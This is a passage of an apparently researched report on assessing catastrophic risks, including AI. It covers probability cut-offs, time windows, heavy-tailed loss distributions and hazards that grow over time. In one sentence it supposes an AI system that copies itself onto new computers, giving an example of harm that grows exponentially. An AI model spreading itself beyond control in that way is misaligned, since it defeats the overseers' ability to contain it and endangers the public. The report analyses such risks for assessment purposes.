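To be included in the 2019 assessment, a risk had to be one that "could credibly occur in the next two years". In guidance for government departments, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, "credibly" generally meant that there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable.

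A cut-off of this kind ignores severity. It would exclude a hypothetical pathogen accident that has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year and would kill 30 million people in Britain, although the expected loss is 150 deaths a year. It would include a factory explosion that has a 1 in 100 chance each year and would kill 100 people, an expected loss of one death a year. The time window determines how many severe but unlikely risks the cut-off excludes. If officials had applied the same 1 in 100,000 cut-off to fifty years instead of one, it would have included any risk with a yearly chance above about 1 in 5 million. The pathogen accident would then have been included, because its chance over fifty years is 1 in 4,000.

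Officials don't seem to have thought the period very important. Later in the same guidance, in a list of reasons for leaving a risk out, they apply the 1 in 100,000 threshold to "the next one to two years". A risk with a yearly chance of 1 in 150,000 meets that threshold over two years but not over one. The guidance also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.001%. This is presumably a typing error, but anyone who followed the percentage would have included risks a hundred times rarer than intended.

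According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document, officials could also exclude a risk because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", and this ground for exclusion matters more for AI. It is likely to rule out a hazard with no history, whatever its true probability, and no later step can restore it.

The European Commission recommends a different rule, according to Boyd and Wilson, who cite a 2023 report by Kevin Kohler on national risk assessments. A country should include any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, however rare, and should ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Under this rule, the pathogen is included because of its severity, whatever time window the country chooses.

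### Boyd and Wilson's six risks

Boyd and Wilson tested how much such choices matter in a March 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied the time window (one year or fifty), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the scenario (a challenging version of each event or the worst case). The ranking differed in 7 of 8 analyses.

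Extending the time window from one year to fifty multiplies the expected deaths from every constant-rate risk by fifty, if every death in the window is counted, so the ranking of those risks stays the same. Switching from a challenging scenario to the worst case can change the ranking, because each risk's probability and death toll change by their own factors.

The scenario alone can't explain all the differences in ranking, though. Two windows, two discount rates and two scenarios make eight combinations. Assuming these are the eight analyses, a ranking that depended only on the scenario would be the same in all four analyses that share a scenario. The number of analyses that differ from a single reference order would then be zero, four or eight, not seven. So the window or the discount rate must have changed the rank of at least one risk.

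If the six yearly chances were constant, the order most likely changed because common events were counted only once, even if they recurred. An event with a 1 in 10 yearly chance is only about ten times as likely to happen at least once in fifty years as in one year, whereas an event with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance is almost fifty times as likely. The rare event's risk therefore grows about five times as much as the common one's, which is enough to move it past a risk ranked close to it. Two adjacent risks changing places would count as "a different order".

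A second result in the same paper is more relevant to severe AI harms. Boyd and Wilson made simple estimates for threats to human survival, counting only people alive today and looking only one year ahead. Several of these threats still had higher expected deaths than all the risks that national assessments commonly include. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that the probabilities are very uncertain. But if the estimates are even roughly right, such threats would reach the top of a list ranked by expected loss even over a single year, provided the list included them. The five national assessments they examined included hardly any.

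### What an empty record proves

All of this assumes that the yearly chance is known, but in practice estimating it is the hard part. The Swiss national assessment put the chance of a certain size of solar storm at 1 in 80 a year in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Boyd and Wilson take this example from Kohler. On the British five-year scale, that revision would lower the storm's score by two bands, from 4 to 2, while shortening the window from five years to two can lower a score by one band at most.

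The record contains even fewer catastrophic AI harms than severe solar storms. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to November 2026, no AI system killed a million people, the threshold in the expert survey described in section 2. How much reassurance should those four years give?

If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a quiet record must have been. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They find the yearly chance that would have produced such a record only one time in twenty, and treat anything higher as hard to square with the evidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

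p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long records this upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After a hundred years without an event, the upper bound is about 3% a year. The approximation is too crude for very short records (four years would give 75%), so the exact formula is better there.

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the yearly chance | Chance over five years at that bound |
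|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 35 | 8% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Four years without a million-death AI disaster are compatible with a yearly chance of 53%, and also with a chance of one in a billion. They rule out only yearly chances above 53%. That figure isn't an estimate of the risk, and few people would believe a number so high.

Four years without a catastrophe also do little to settle the argument between people who hold less extreme views. The highest figure from the expert panel, 21.5% over five years, is equivalent to a constant 4.7% a year. The panel's definition of catastrophe was broader than a million deaths, but this example uses the figure anyway. If the true rate was 4.7% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe was 82%. If it was one in a million a year, four such years were practically certain. Someone who began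 by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put 45% on the higher one, down from 50%.

The old British cut-off of a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance looks even less suitable because an assessor would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the chance is lower. Any judgement that an AI catastrophe is less likely than that has to rest on other evidence, such as what the systems can do and what would prevent them from causing one.

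Return periods are easier to estimate for rivers because a year without a flood still yields a measurement. USGS asks for at least ten years of data before calculating one, and hydrologists use the river's highest flow in each year to estimate flows they haven't yet seen. A year without an AI catastrophe is recorded only as a zero. Nuclear war presents the same difficulty, which *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) partly addresses by using documented close calls. It estimates a yearly hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert, well below the 8% that the 35 years without nuclear war since the Cold War would permit. The study finds that, even with the close calls, so short a period only weakly constrains estimates of the current risk.

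## Heavy tails: why short records and short windows miss most of the loss

An assessor needs to know how large an AI catastrophe might be, as well as its yearly chance. The examples in section 3 gave each event a single fixed loss, but real disasters of the same kind differ enormously in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for interstate wars since 1823. The Second World War had 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

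When sizes vary this much, very large events can be common enough to account for most of the total loss. Statisticians call such a distribution of sizes heavy-tailed. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events near or beyond the most extreme on record, helps estimate how much of the loss a short record misses.

### Yearly maxima and events over a threshold

Hydrologists often start with a river's highest flow in each year, a method called block maxima. If a year's flows behave like many independent draws from one distribution, the yearly maxima approximately follow a generalized extreme value distribution, for nearly any pattern of everyday flows. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* gives the formula:

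Pr(M ≤ s) = exp{−[1 + ξ(s − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

M is the year's largest flow and s is any level of interest. The location μ sets roughly where the maxima cluster, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape parameter ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is below zero, no flood can exceed a certain ceiling. If ξ is zero, the formula takes a slightly different form, and the chance of exceeding a level falls exponentially as the level rises. If ξ is above zero, the chance falls more slowly, as a power of the level, and the tail is heavy.

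Turning the formula round gives the return level, the size of event exceeded on average once in a given return period. For an invented river with μ at 1,000 cubic metres a second and σ at 200, the return levels are:

| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,360 | 1,450 | 1,830 |
| 100 years | 1,600 | 1,920 | 4,590 |
| 1,000 years | 1,750 | 2,380 | 13,250 |

The three rivers look similar over ten years. At ξ = 0, each tenfold lengthening of the period adds about 460 to the level. At ξ = 0.5, each tenfold lengthening multiplies the level by a factor that approaches 10^ξ, or about 3.2. At ξ = −0.2, the level approaches an upper limit of 2,000.

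Yearly maxima waste data, because the second-largest flood of a wet year may exceed the largest of a dry one. Analysts can instead keep every event above a high threshold, a method called peaks over threshold. The amount w by which such an event exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

Pr(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is another scale parameter, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. The method suits disasters that don't happen every year, and *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies it to losses and deaths from climate-related events. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the formula may not describe the tail accurately if the threshold is low, but a high threshold may leave only a couple of dozen events to work with.

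The shape parameter also determines how informative an average is. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite and the average of a record settles very slowly. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is also infinite, so the average tends to keep rising as the record grows. Both formulas assume that the parameters stay fixed (section 5 covers parameters that change).

### A Pareto example

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^α, where m is the size of the smallest event counted and α equals 1/ξ. Suppose the death tolls from one kind of disaster follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000 deaths and an α of 1.1.

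Half of these disasters kill fewer than 1,900 people, but the average death toll is 11,000, and only 7% of events exceed it. The deadliest 1% of events each kill more than 66,000 people, and their average toll is about 724,000. They therefore contribute about 7,240 deaths to the overall average of 11,000, or 66% of the expected loss.

Even a carefully kept record of 50 such disasters has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing none from the worst 1%. Without them, the average toll in the record would be around 3,800, about a third of the true figure.

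The exponent matters a great deal, as these distributions show:

| Distribution of severities | ξ | Largest event in a record ten times as long | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | larger by a fixed amount | 6% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 times as large | 10% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.6 times as large | 22% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 0.91 | 8.1 times as large | 66% |

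A heavy tail doesn't change the arithmetic of section 3. If one of these disasters happens every year, a window ten times as long still has ten times the expected loss. But an assessor who asks what will probably happen, instead of calculating the expected loss, gets a different answer. The comparison here is with a steady harm that kills 3,500 people every year. "Typical" means the median, the total that half of all such windows would exceed.

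| Window | Steady harm | Disaster, typical total | Disaster, expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17,500 | about 15,000 | 55,000 |
| 50 years | 175,000 | about 220,000 | 550,000 |

The steady harm has the higher typical total over five years, but the disaster has the higher typical total over fifty, even though neither yearly rate has changed. The disaster has the higher expected loss over both periods. Fewer than one in ten five-year windows would reach the expected 55,000 deaths, so an official who ranked the disaster first by expected loss would usually look mistaken at the end of the five years.

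*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses people's heights to show how far a typical value can fall below the average. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone who measured only a few dozen people would greatly underestimate the average height.

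British officials discard highly unlikely extremes when they write "reasonable worst case" scenarios, and this can also leave out most of the loss. Discarding the worst 1% of events removes two thirds of the expected deaths in the Pareto example, but only 6% for an exponential distribution. A shorter window also makes the exclusion easier to justify, because a window with five events has only a 5% chance of including one from the worst 1%, compared with 40% for a window with fifty. Such a scenario may still be the right basis for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but not for ranking a heavy-tailed risk against an ordinary one.

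### Wars, epidemics and other disasters

War provides some of the best evidence for heavy tails. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. On average, conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths came 24 years apart, those with at least 5 million came 93 years apart, and those with at least 50 million came 346 years apart.

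Conflicts ten times larger were therefore only about four times rarer. Because size grew faster than frequency fell, the rarest conflicts account for most of the deaths. At these rates, a five-year window has about a 5% chance of including the start of a conflict that kills 5 million people, and about a 1.4% chance of including the start of one that kills 50 million.

The following table lists shape parameters from published studies. Some of the studies report the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the Pareto exponent used above, so those figures have been converted to ξ.

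| Data | Threshold | Events above it | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 7,061 battle deaths | 51 | about 1.9 |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25,000 deaths | 331 | 1.5 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 200,000 deaths | 25 | 1.6 |

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics, with a median toll of 76,000 deaths and an average of 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb name only war deaths and operational losses as comparably erratic. Operational losses, the banking term for losses from fraud, human error and failed systems, are more similar to cyber losses than war deaths are.

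Other disasters also have heavy tails. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, a 2016 study, pooled deaths from causes including floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and transport accidents. The fitted exponent converts to a ξ of about 2.1. The study's category of miscellaneous accidents has a lower ξ, about 1.2. All these values are above 1, so the mean would be infinite if nothing limited the losses.

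The result depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with the attacks and battles inside them. The exponents for events inside a war cluster around a value that converts to a ξ of 0.67, low enough for a finite mean. An AI assessor must likewise choose whether to count a thousand fraudulent transfers by copies of one AI agent as a thousand small incidents or one large one, and only the second count would show that they shared a cause.

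Wars also show how long a quiet period must last before it is good evidence that the risk has fallen. Clauset counted 19 interstate wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, but only five from 1940 to 2003. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as this "long peace", which many scholars have seen as a lasting change. The pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically convincing. In the same model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any given century.

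### Unstable estimates and a ceiling on losses

Estimates of ξ are uncertain because there are so few very large events. The estimate for epidemics has a standard error of 0.52, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.6 to 2.6. In a record ten times as long, the deadliest epidemic would kill about four times as many people as the deadliest in the current record if ξ is 0.6, and about 400 times as many if ξ is 2.6, ignoring the limit set by the size of the population.

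Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* and found that the estimate of ξ keeps falling as the threshold rises, although it should stay constant once the generalized Pareto formula applies. Corral showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the full record at least as well and produces the same decline in ξ. A log-normal always has a finite mean. For the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people, a power law fits about as well as the log-normal.

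This objection undermines the claim of an infinite mean, but the record could still be missing most of the loss. The log-normal curve that Corral fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths. Much of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Capping each epidemic at 8 billion deaths lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is still nearly three times the average in the record. These figures depend on loosely estimated parameters, but they show that rejecting the power law doesn't make the historical average safe to use.

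An infinite mean is impossible because no war or epidemic can kill more people than exist, and no financial loss can exceed the world's wealth. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their method. They first transform the death tolls, leaving ordinary ones almost unchanged but stretching those near the world's population towards infinity. They then fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed figures and convert the results back. This gives what they call a shadow mean, an average that includes possible events larger than any in the record.

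For wars, with past death tolls scaled to today's population, the shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average, depending on the threshold. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. In both cases, the estimated mean loss is finite but substantially larger than the recorded average.

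If a Pareto tail with ξ = 1.5 continued unchanged from 25,000 deaths up to the ceiling of 8 billion, more than half of the expected deaths would come from events that killed over 800 million people. No conflict or epidemic in these records killed that many. Some process might make such events much rarer than the formula implies, or technology might make them more common. We can't tell which from past disasters, yet most of the estimate depends on the answer. An assessor who leaves such events out is in effect assigning them zero probability.

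*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes that forecasting a single number makes no sense for heavy-tailed losses, because the mean lies so far out in the tail that almost nobody observes it. Estimating the probability that a loss will exceed a given size is more useful, since an assessor can do this even if the mean is unknown or infinite.

### Fits to AI incident data

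No AI disaster has killed a million people, but there are now large databases of smaller AI incidents, and at least one study has fitted a power law to them. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They fitted an exponent of 2.53 to the number of reports per incident, which converts to a ξ of about 0.65.

This exponent describes press attention rather than harm, and an incident that does a thousand times as much damage doesn't necessarily get a thousand times as many articles. The grouping method may also have cut off the tail, because the software retrieved 150 similar reports for each article in each of its two searches, and the largest incident has 151 reports. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 351 known incidents, it split them into 476.

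Databases that do record harm mostly use coarse scales. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. Giudici and colleagues stress that the levels provide only an order, so these counts don't show how heavy the tail is. A 5 might mean ten times the damage of a 4 or ten thousand times, and ξ depends on that ratio.

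*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 study, also has few severe incidents to draw on for self-driving cars and related systems. It classes 96% of the incidents involving these systems as negligible or minor and only three as substantial, including one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, made finer measurements of language models' errors by putting 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights and having other AI models grade each error on a scale up to 4. For 17 of the 21, the share of bad errors fell more slowly with severity than an exponential curve would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Because the scale stops at 4, the results can't show whether this pattern continues for much larger harms, and the grades measure how misleading an answer is rather than the damage it would do.

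Wang also tested whether small errors predict severe ones. Using errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions gave too low a figure for 17 models, and came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four. The tail had much the same slope for both sets of questions, but hard questions made errors of every size more common. An extrapolation from today's AI incidents could fail in the same way if later systems do harder and more consequential work. (Section 7 covers forecasts of how often a model will misbehave.)

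Without usable loss data, analysts borrow from other fields. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the finances of companies that sell AI subscriptions, suggests using cloud outages and software supply chain failures as substitutes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with data on similar equipment that doesn't use AI, such as conventional warehouse robots. The analyst then adds a small probability of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed size distribution, such as a generalized Pareto. Experts choose that probability and the shape parameter ξ by judgement, so the heavy tail in the result comes from their assumptions.

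The choice of ξ has large consequences. Suppose AI incidents that cost at least $10 million follow a Pareto distribution. At ξ = 0.5, one in a million of them would cost at least $10 billion. At ξ = 0.65, the value from news coverage, about one in 40,000 would, and at ξ = 1.5, the value from wars, one in a hundred would. Existing AI data can't rule out any of these values, so an honest assessment would report results for several of them, even though the range will be uncomfortably wide.

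### Where a heavy tail for AI could come from

AI incident data can't settle the matter, so the best remaining evidence is about causes. Clauset and colleagues studied how yearly deaths changed within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, deaths could rise tenfold or a hundredfold from one year to the next, about as often as they fell by the same factor. In a few conflicts, deaths multiplied this way several times and the total became enormous, while most conflicts stayed small. Length alone explained little of the difference in size. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, though, which helps explain why the distribution of civil war sizes has a thinner tail than that of wars between states.

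Exponential growth can turn thin-tailed growth rates into heavy-tailed harms, as Taleb (2020) observes of epidemic deaths in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. Suppose a harm grows exponentially for a fixed time before someone stops it, and growth rates across outbreaks follow an exponential distribution. The final sizes then follow a Pareto distribution, and ξ equals the average growth rate multiplied by the time. At an average rate of 0.1 a day, ten days of growth give ξ = 1 and five days give ξ = 0.5. Stopping outbreaks in half the time would therefore make each one smaller and the tail less heavy.

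The harm from an engineered pathogen, a self-spreading cyberattack or an AI system that copies itself onto new computers could grow like this, but the harm from a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice would not, unless many other people received the same advice. Heavy tails are therefore more plausible for catastrophic misuse and loss of control than for most of the incidents now in the databases, so those incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophic harms.

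Insurers already see some movement toward heavier tails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents per use of AI appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that the distribution of losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes another mechanism, in which an AI system changes suddenly when it passes a critical point. A control parameter a, which might represent computing power or the strength of attacks on the system, fluctuates at random. The loss is zero while a stays below a threshold a₀. Above a₀, the system moves to a new state x and causes a loss Y proportional to x^p, where p sets how fast the loss grows with x.

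The main theorem assumes that a loss larger than y happens exactly when a exceeds the threshold a₀ by at least an offset η(y), which shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, the chance of an enormous loss would be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. A developer could estimate the danger by monitoring a, without waiting for disasters.

The offset doesn't shrink in Perrier's own working example. This is a fold, a standard form from the mathematics of sudden change, in which x grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold. The loss is then proportional to (a − a₀)^(p/2), and solving for the distance gives

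η(y) ∝ y^(2/p)

which increases with y. If p = 2, a loss ten times as large requires a to go ten times as far past the threshold, and a system that has only just crossed it causes almost no loss. The chance of a huge loss can therefore be far smaller than the chance of crossing.

In the fold example, the tail of the losses comes from the tail the analyst assumes for a. With p = 2, an exponential tail for a gives an exponential tail for the losses, and a heavy tail gives a heavy one. Perrier gets a generalized Pareto distribution by assuming a suitable tail for a, so the example doesn't explain why AI losses would be heavy-tailed.

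The paper also allows for a state that becomes infinitely large at the threshold, in proportion to (a − a₀)^(−m). The offset shrinks in that case, but the theorem's inequality has to be reversed because the largest losses now happen closest to the threshold. A loss exceeds y only if a lands between a₀ and a₀ + η(y). This creates a heavy tail, with ξ = mp, from ordinary fluctuations in a, but it also means that a system far past the threshold would do less harm than one barely past it, which is hard to believe if a stands for computing power or the strength of an attack.

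One weaker result holds in every version of the model. A large loss can't happen unless the parameter *a* crosses its threshold, so the chance of crossing is an upper limit on the chance of a large loss. A developer who knew what *a* represents and where its threshold lies could use that limit without knowing ξ, but Perrier says that what *a* represents is still debated.

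## Hazards that grow: replacing the return period

The return periods in section 3 and the return levels in section 4 assume that the hazard stays the same from year to year. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, give an example of a hazard that grows. A flood with a 100-year return period in the climate of 2015 might have a 90-year return period in the climate of 2065 and a 70-year one in 2100. Each figure is right for its own year, but none gives the chance of such a flood during the life of a bridge that opens in 2015 and closes in 2064.

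If the yearly chance of an event is constant, the return period gives both the average wait for the next event and the chance of at least one event over any number of years. No single number gives both when the yearly chance changes, so an assessor has to use the chance for each year.

Let p_t be the chance that the event happens in year t if it hasn't happened before. As in section 3, the chance of at least one event in N years is 100% minus the chance of none:

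P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

The short form is 1 − ∏(1 − p_t), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for every year. If the chance is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, the total chance over the three years is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 6.9%. If every p_t equals 1/T, the formula reduces to the one in section 3.

The arithmetic is hardly more difficult than before, but the formula requires a probability of the harm for every year in the window, including years for which nobody has data.

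### A steady risk and a doubling one

Suppose an assessor has to rank two risks. Risk A has a 5% chance of occurring each year and a severity of 1, which could stand for a billion dollars. Risk B has a severity of 100, and its chance of occurring starts at 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year. The table counts every occurrence.

| Window | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Larger risk |
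|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.01 | A |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.03 | A |
| 4 years | 0.20 | 0.15 | A |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.31 | B |
| 10 years | 0.50 | about 10 | B |

Over two years, A is more than three times as large as B, but over ten years, B is about twenty times as large as A. The longer window reverses their order because B's yearly chance grows. In section 3, where the risks were constant, a longer window could not reorder them as long as the assessor counted every occurrence.

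B has a 9.9% chance of happening at least once in ten years. An assessor who applied the first-year chance of 0.01% to all ten years would get 0.1%, about a hundredth of the true figure. The assessor would then put B's expected loss at 0.1 and rank A first by five to one. Lengthening the window therefore doesn't help if the assessor uses the first year's rate for every year.

Most of B's expected loss also comes late. With yearly doubling, each new year adds slightly more than all the earlier years combined. The last three of the ten years contribute 88% of the expected loss, so a seven-year window would miss that 88% even if the assessor knew B's growth rate exactly.

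### If the growth stops

B's ten-year figure depends on the doubling continuing for the whole decade. The doubling can't continue much longer, because the yearly chance would reach 82% in year 14 and pass 100% in year 15. Every hazard that grows exponentially eventually has to level off or fall, and the result depends heavily on when that happens.

Suppose B doubles as before until year five, when its yearly chance is 0.16%, and then follows one of three paths.

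| B's yearly chance after year five | Yearly chance in year ten | Ten-year expected loss from B | Ten-year expected loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps doubling | 5.12% | about 10 | 0.50 |
| stays at 0.16% | 0.16% | about 1.1 | 0.50 |
| halves every year | 0.005% | about 0.47 | 0.50 |

If the growth stops, B still ranks first, but its loss is about a ninth of what it would have been. If the chance falls as quickly as it rose, A ranks first again, but the result is too close to mean much. If the assessor counted A at most once, A's ten-year loss would be 0.40 and B would stay just ahead.

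The three paths are identical for the first five years, so we could not tell from a record of those years which one B is on. There is also a 99.7% chance that B will not happen in that time, which would leave the record blank. Rootzén and Katz make the same point about climate trends, where a straight line and a curve may fit the past almost equally well but give quite different projections.

An assessor who can't tell which path is right might give each a probability and take the weighted average of the losses. In this example, the worst path, continued doubling, would dominate that average. Even at a probability of only 5%, it would add about 0.5 to B's expected loss, as much as A's entire expected loss. The ranking would then depend on a small probability that the assessor had to judge without data. A two-year window avoids that judgement only by leaving out the later years, when it affects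 the result.

### Design life level

Flood engineers usually have to decide how high to build a dike that will stand for fifty years. Rootzén and Katz propose that they first choose the years of service and an acceptable chance of flooding. The design life level is the water level that has exactly that chance of being exceeded at least once during those years.

To find it, an engineer needs a separate distribution for each year's highest water, such as the generalized extreme value distribution from section 4 with parameters that change over time. Let G_t(x) be the chance that the water stays below level x throughout year t. For a 5% risk between 2015 and 2064, the engineer looks for the x at which

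G₂₀₁₅(x) × G₂₀₁₆(x) × … × G₂₀₆₄(x) = 0.95

This is the general formula again, with 1 − G_t(x) as the yearly chance.

In Rootzén and Katz's hypothetical dike example, the location and scale parameters both start at 1 and rise by 0.002 a year, while the shape parameter stays at 0.1. The design life level for a 5% risk is 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed the 2015 climate would last would choose 10.9 metres. By the same formulas, a dike of that height would have a risk of about 6.5%. The starting date also matters, because a dike would have to be 12.6 metres high to have the same 5% risk from 2065 to 2114.

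Ignoring the trend understates the risk by about a quarter for the dike and a hundredfold for risk B. The error is smaller for the dike because its risk grows more slowly, with the yearly chance of water topping the lower dike rising by only about 1% a year.

The total risk over a period can obscure a much higher risk in its final year. Olsen, Lambert and Haimes (1998), in *Risk of Extreme Events Under Nonstationary Conditions*, warned that the risk in some future year could greatly exceed the average over a project's life. In one example, Rootzén and Katz estimated a 10% chance that the temperature in Fort Collins, Colorado, would stay above 24°F for a whole winter at least once between 2021 and 2100. That averages about 0.13% a year, but the chance rises from negligible in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100, about sixteen times the average.

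Rootzén and Katz therefore offer a variant, the minimax design life level, which limits the chance of the event in the year when that chance is highest. To keep the chance of flooding at or below 0.1% in every year from 2015 to 2064, the dike has to be 12.0 metres high. Risk B would exceed a limit of 0.1% a year in year five, when its cumulative chance is only 0.3%.

Engineers are still working on easier ways to calculate such figures. *A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (Awasthi, Archfield and Sankarasubramanian, 2025) derives a formula that directly gives the design flood over a planning period. The formula gives the traditional answer when the river's behaviour isn't changing. Among the 40 American river basins studied, those in dry regions departed furthest from the traditional assumption.

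A design life level for AI losses would have to account for both growth and the heavy tails described in section 4. Suppose ten independent AI incidents costing at least $10 million each happen this year, and their costs follow a Pareto distribution. The table gives the cost that the largest incident of the next five years has a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Shape parameter ξ | Ten incidents every year | Ten this year, doubling every year |
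|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $310 million | $780 million |
| 0.65 | $880 million | $2.9 billion |
| 1.5 | $300 billion | $4.7 trillion |

If the incident rate doubles every year, the number of incidents over five years rises from 50 to 310, a factor of 6.2. This multiplies the design life level by 6.2 to the power ξ, which is about 2.5 in the top row and 15 in the bottom one, so growth matters more when the tail is heavier. But over five years, uncertainty about ξ matters more than growth. Moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies the level by about a thousand without growth and by about six thousand with it.

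### Why the average wait is a poor substitute

An older way to rescue the return period is to keep its definition as an average wait and calculate that wait from changing yearly chances. Olsen and colleagues took this approach in 1998. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, later set out a general framework for it. The result is the expected waiting time. TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* gives the formula, which written out is:

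E = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

Each term after the first is the chance that the event still hasn't happened after one more year. If the yearly chance is always 1%, the terms add up to 100 years, the ordinary return period.

The expected waiting time depends on years long after any assessment window has closed, which is one reason Rootzén and Katz reject it. For their 11.5-metre dike, it is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if the trend stops in 2064. The risk during the dike's planned fifty years of service is 5% either way, but an engineer comparing only the waiting times would think the dike three times as safe in the second case.

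They also object that the average gives little information about how the possible waiting times are spread. The whole distribution can be calculated from the average if the yearly chance is constant, but if the chance changes, the same average could describe an event that will almost certainly come in the middle of the century or one that will come either very soon or very late.

Risk B gives more extreme results than the dike.

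| Path of B's yearly chance | Chance within ten years | Expected waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| doubles until it reaches 100% | 9.9% | 12.7 years |
| doubles until year ten, then stays at 5.12% | 9.9% | 27.5 years |
| doubles until year five, then stays at 0.16% | 1.1% | 628 years |
| doubles until year five, then halves every year | 0.5% | infinite |

The first two rows have the same ten-year risk, but their waiting times differ by a factor of two. The event in the last row has more than a 99% chance of never happening, so its average wait is infinite, yet its expected loss over ten years is almost as large as A's.

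The measure is still used. Badika and Agarwal (2026), in *Estimating Climate-Driven Non-Stationary Flood Return Periods*, apply it to floods under climate change. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, looked for a way to avoid the long sum, which can take a lot of computing. In one of their examples, an event has a return period of 200 years today and becomes more frequent by 0.01% a year. The first 500 terms of the sum give 73% of the true expected waiting time, and the first 1,000 give 97%. To get that close, an analyst has to specify the event's probability in each of the next 1,000 years.

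Calvani and Perona also worked out how little a hazard's return period must change each year for the ordinary return period to remain usable. With the strictest limit they tested, 0.05 years per year, the ordinary calculation was off by about 5%. For an event with a 100-year return period, that limit allows the frequency to grow by roughly 0.05% a year. Risk B's return period falls from 10,000 years to 5,000 between its first and second years, so no such approximation could apply to it.

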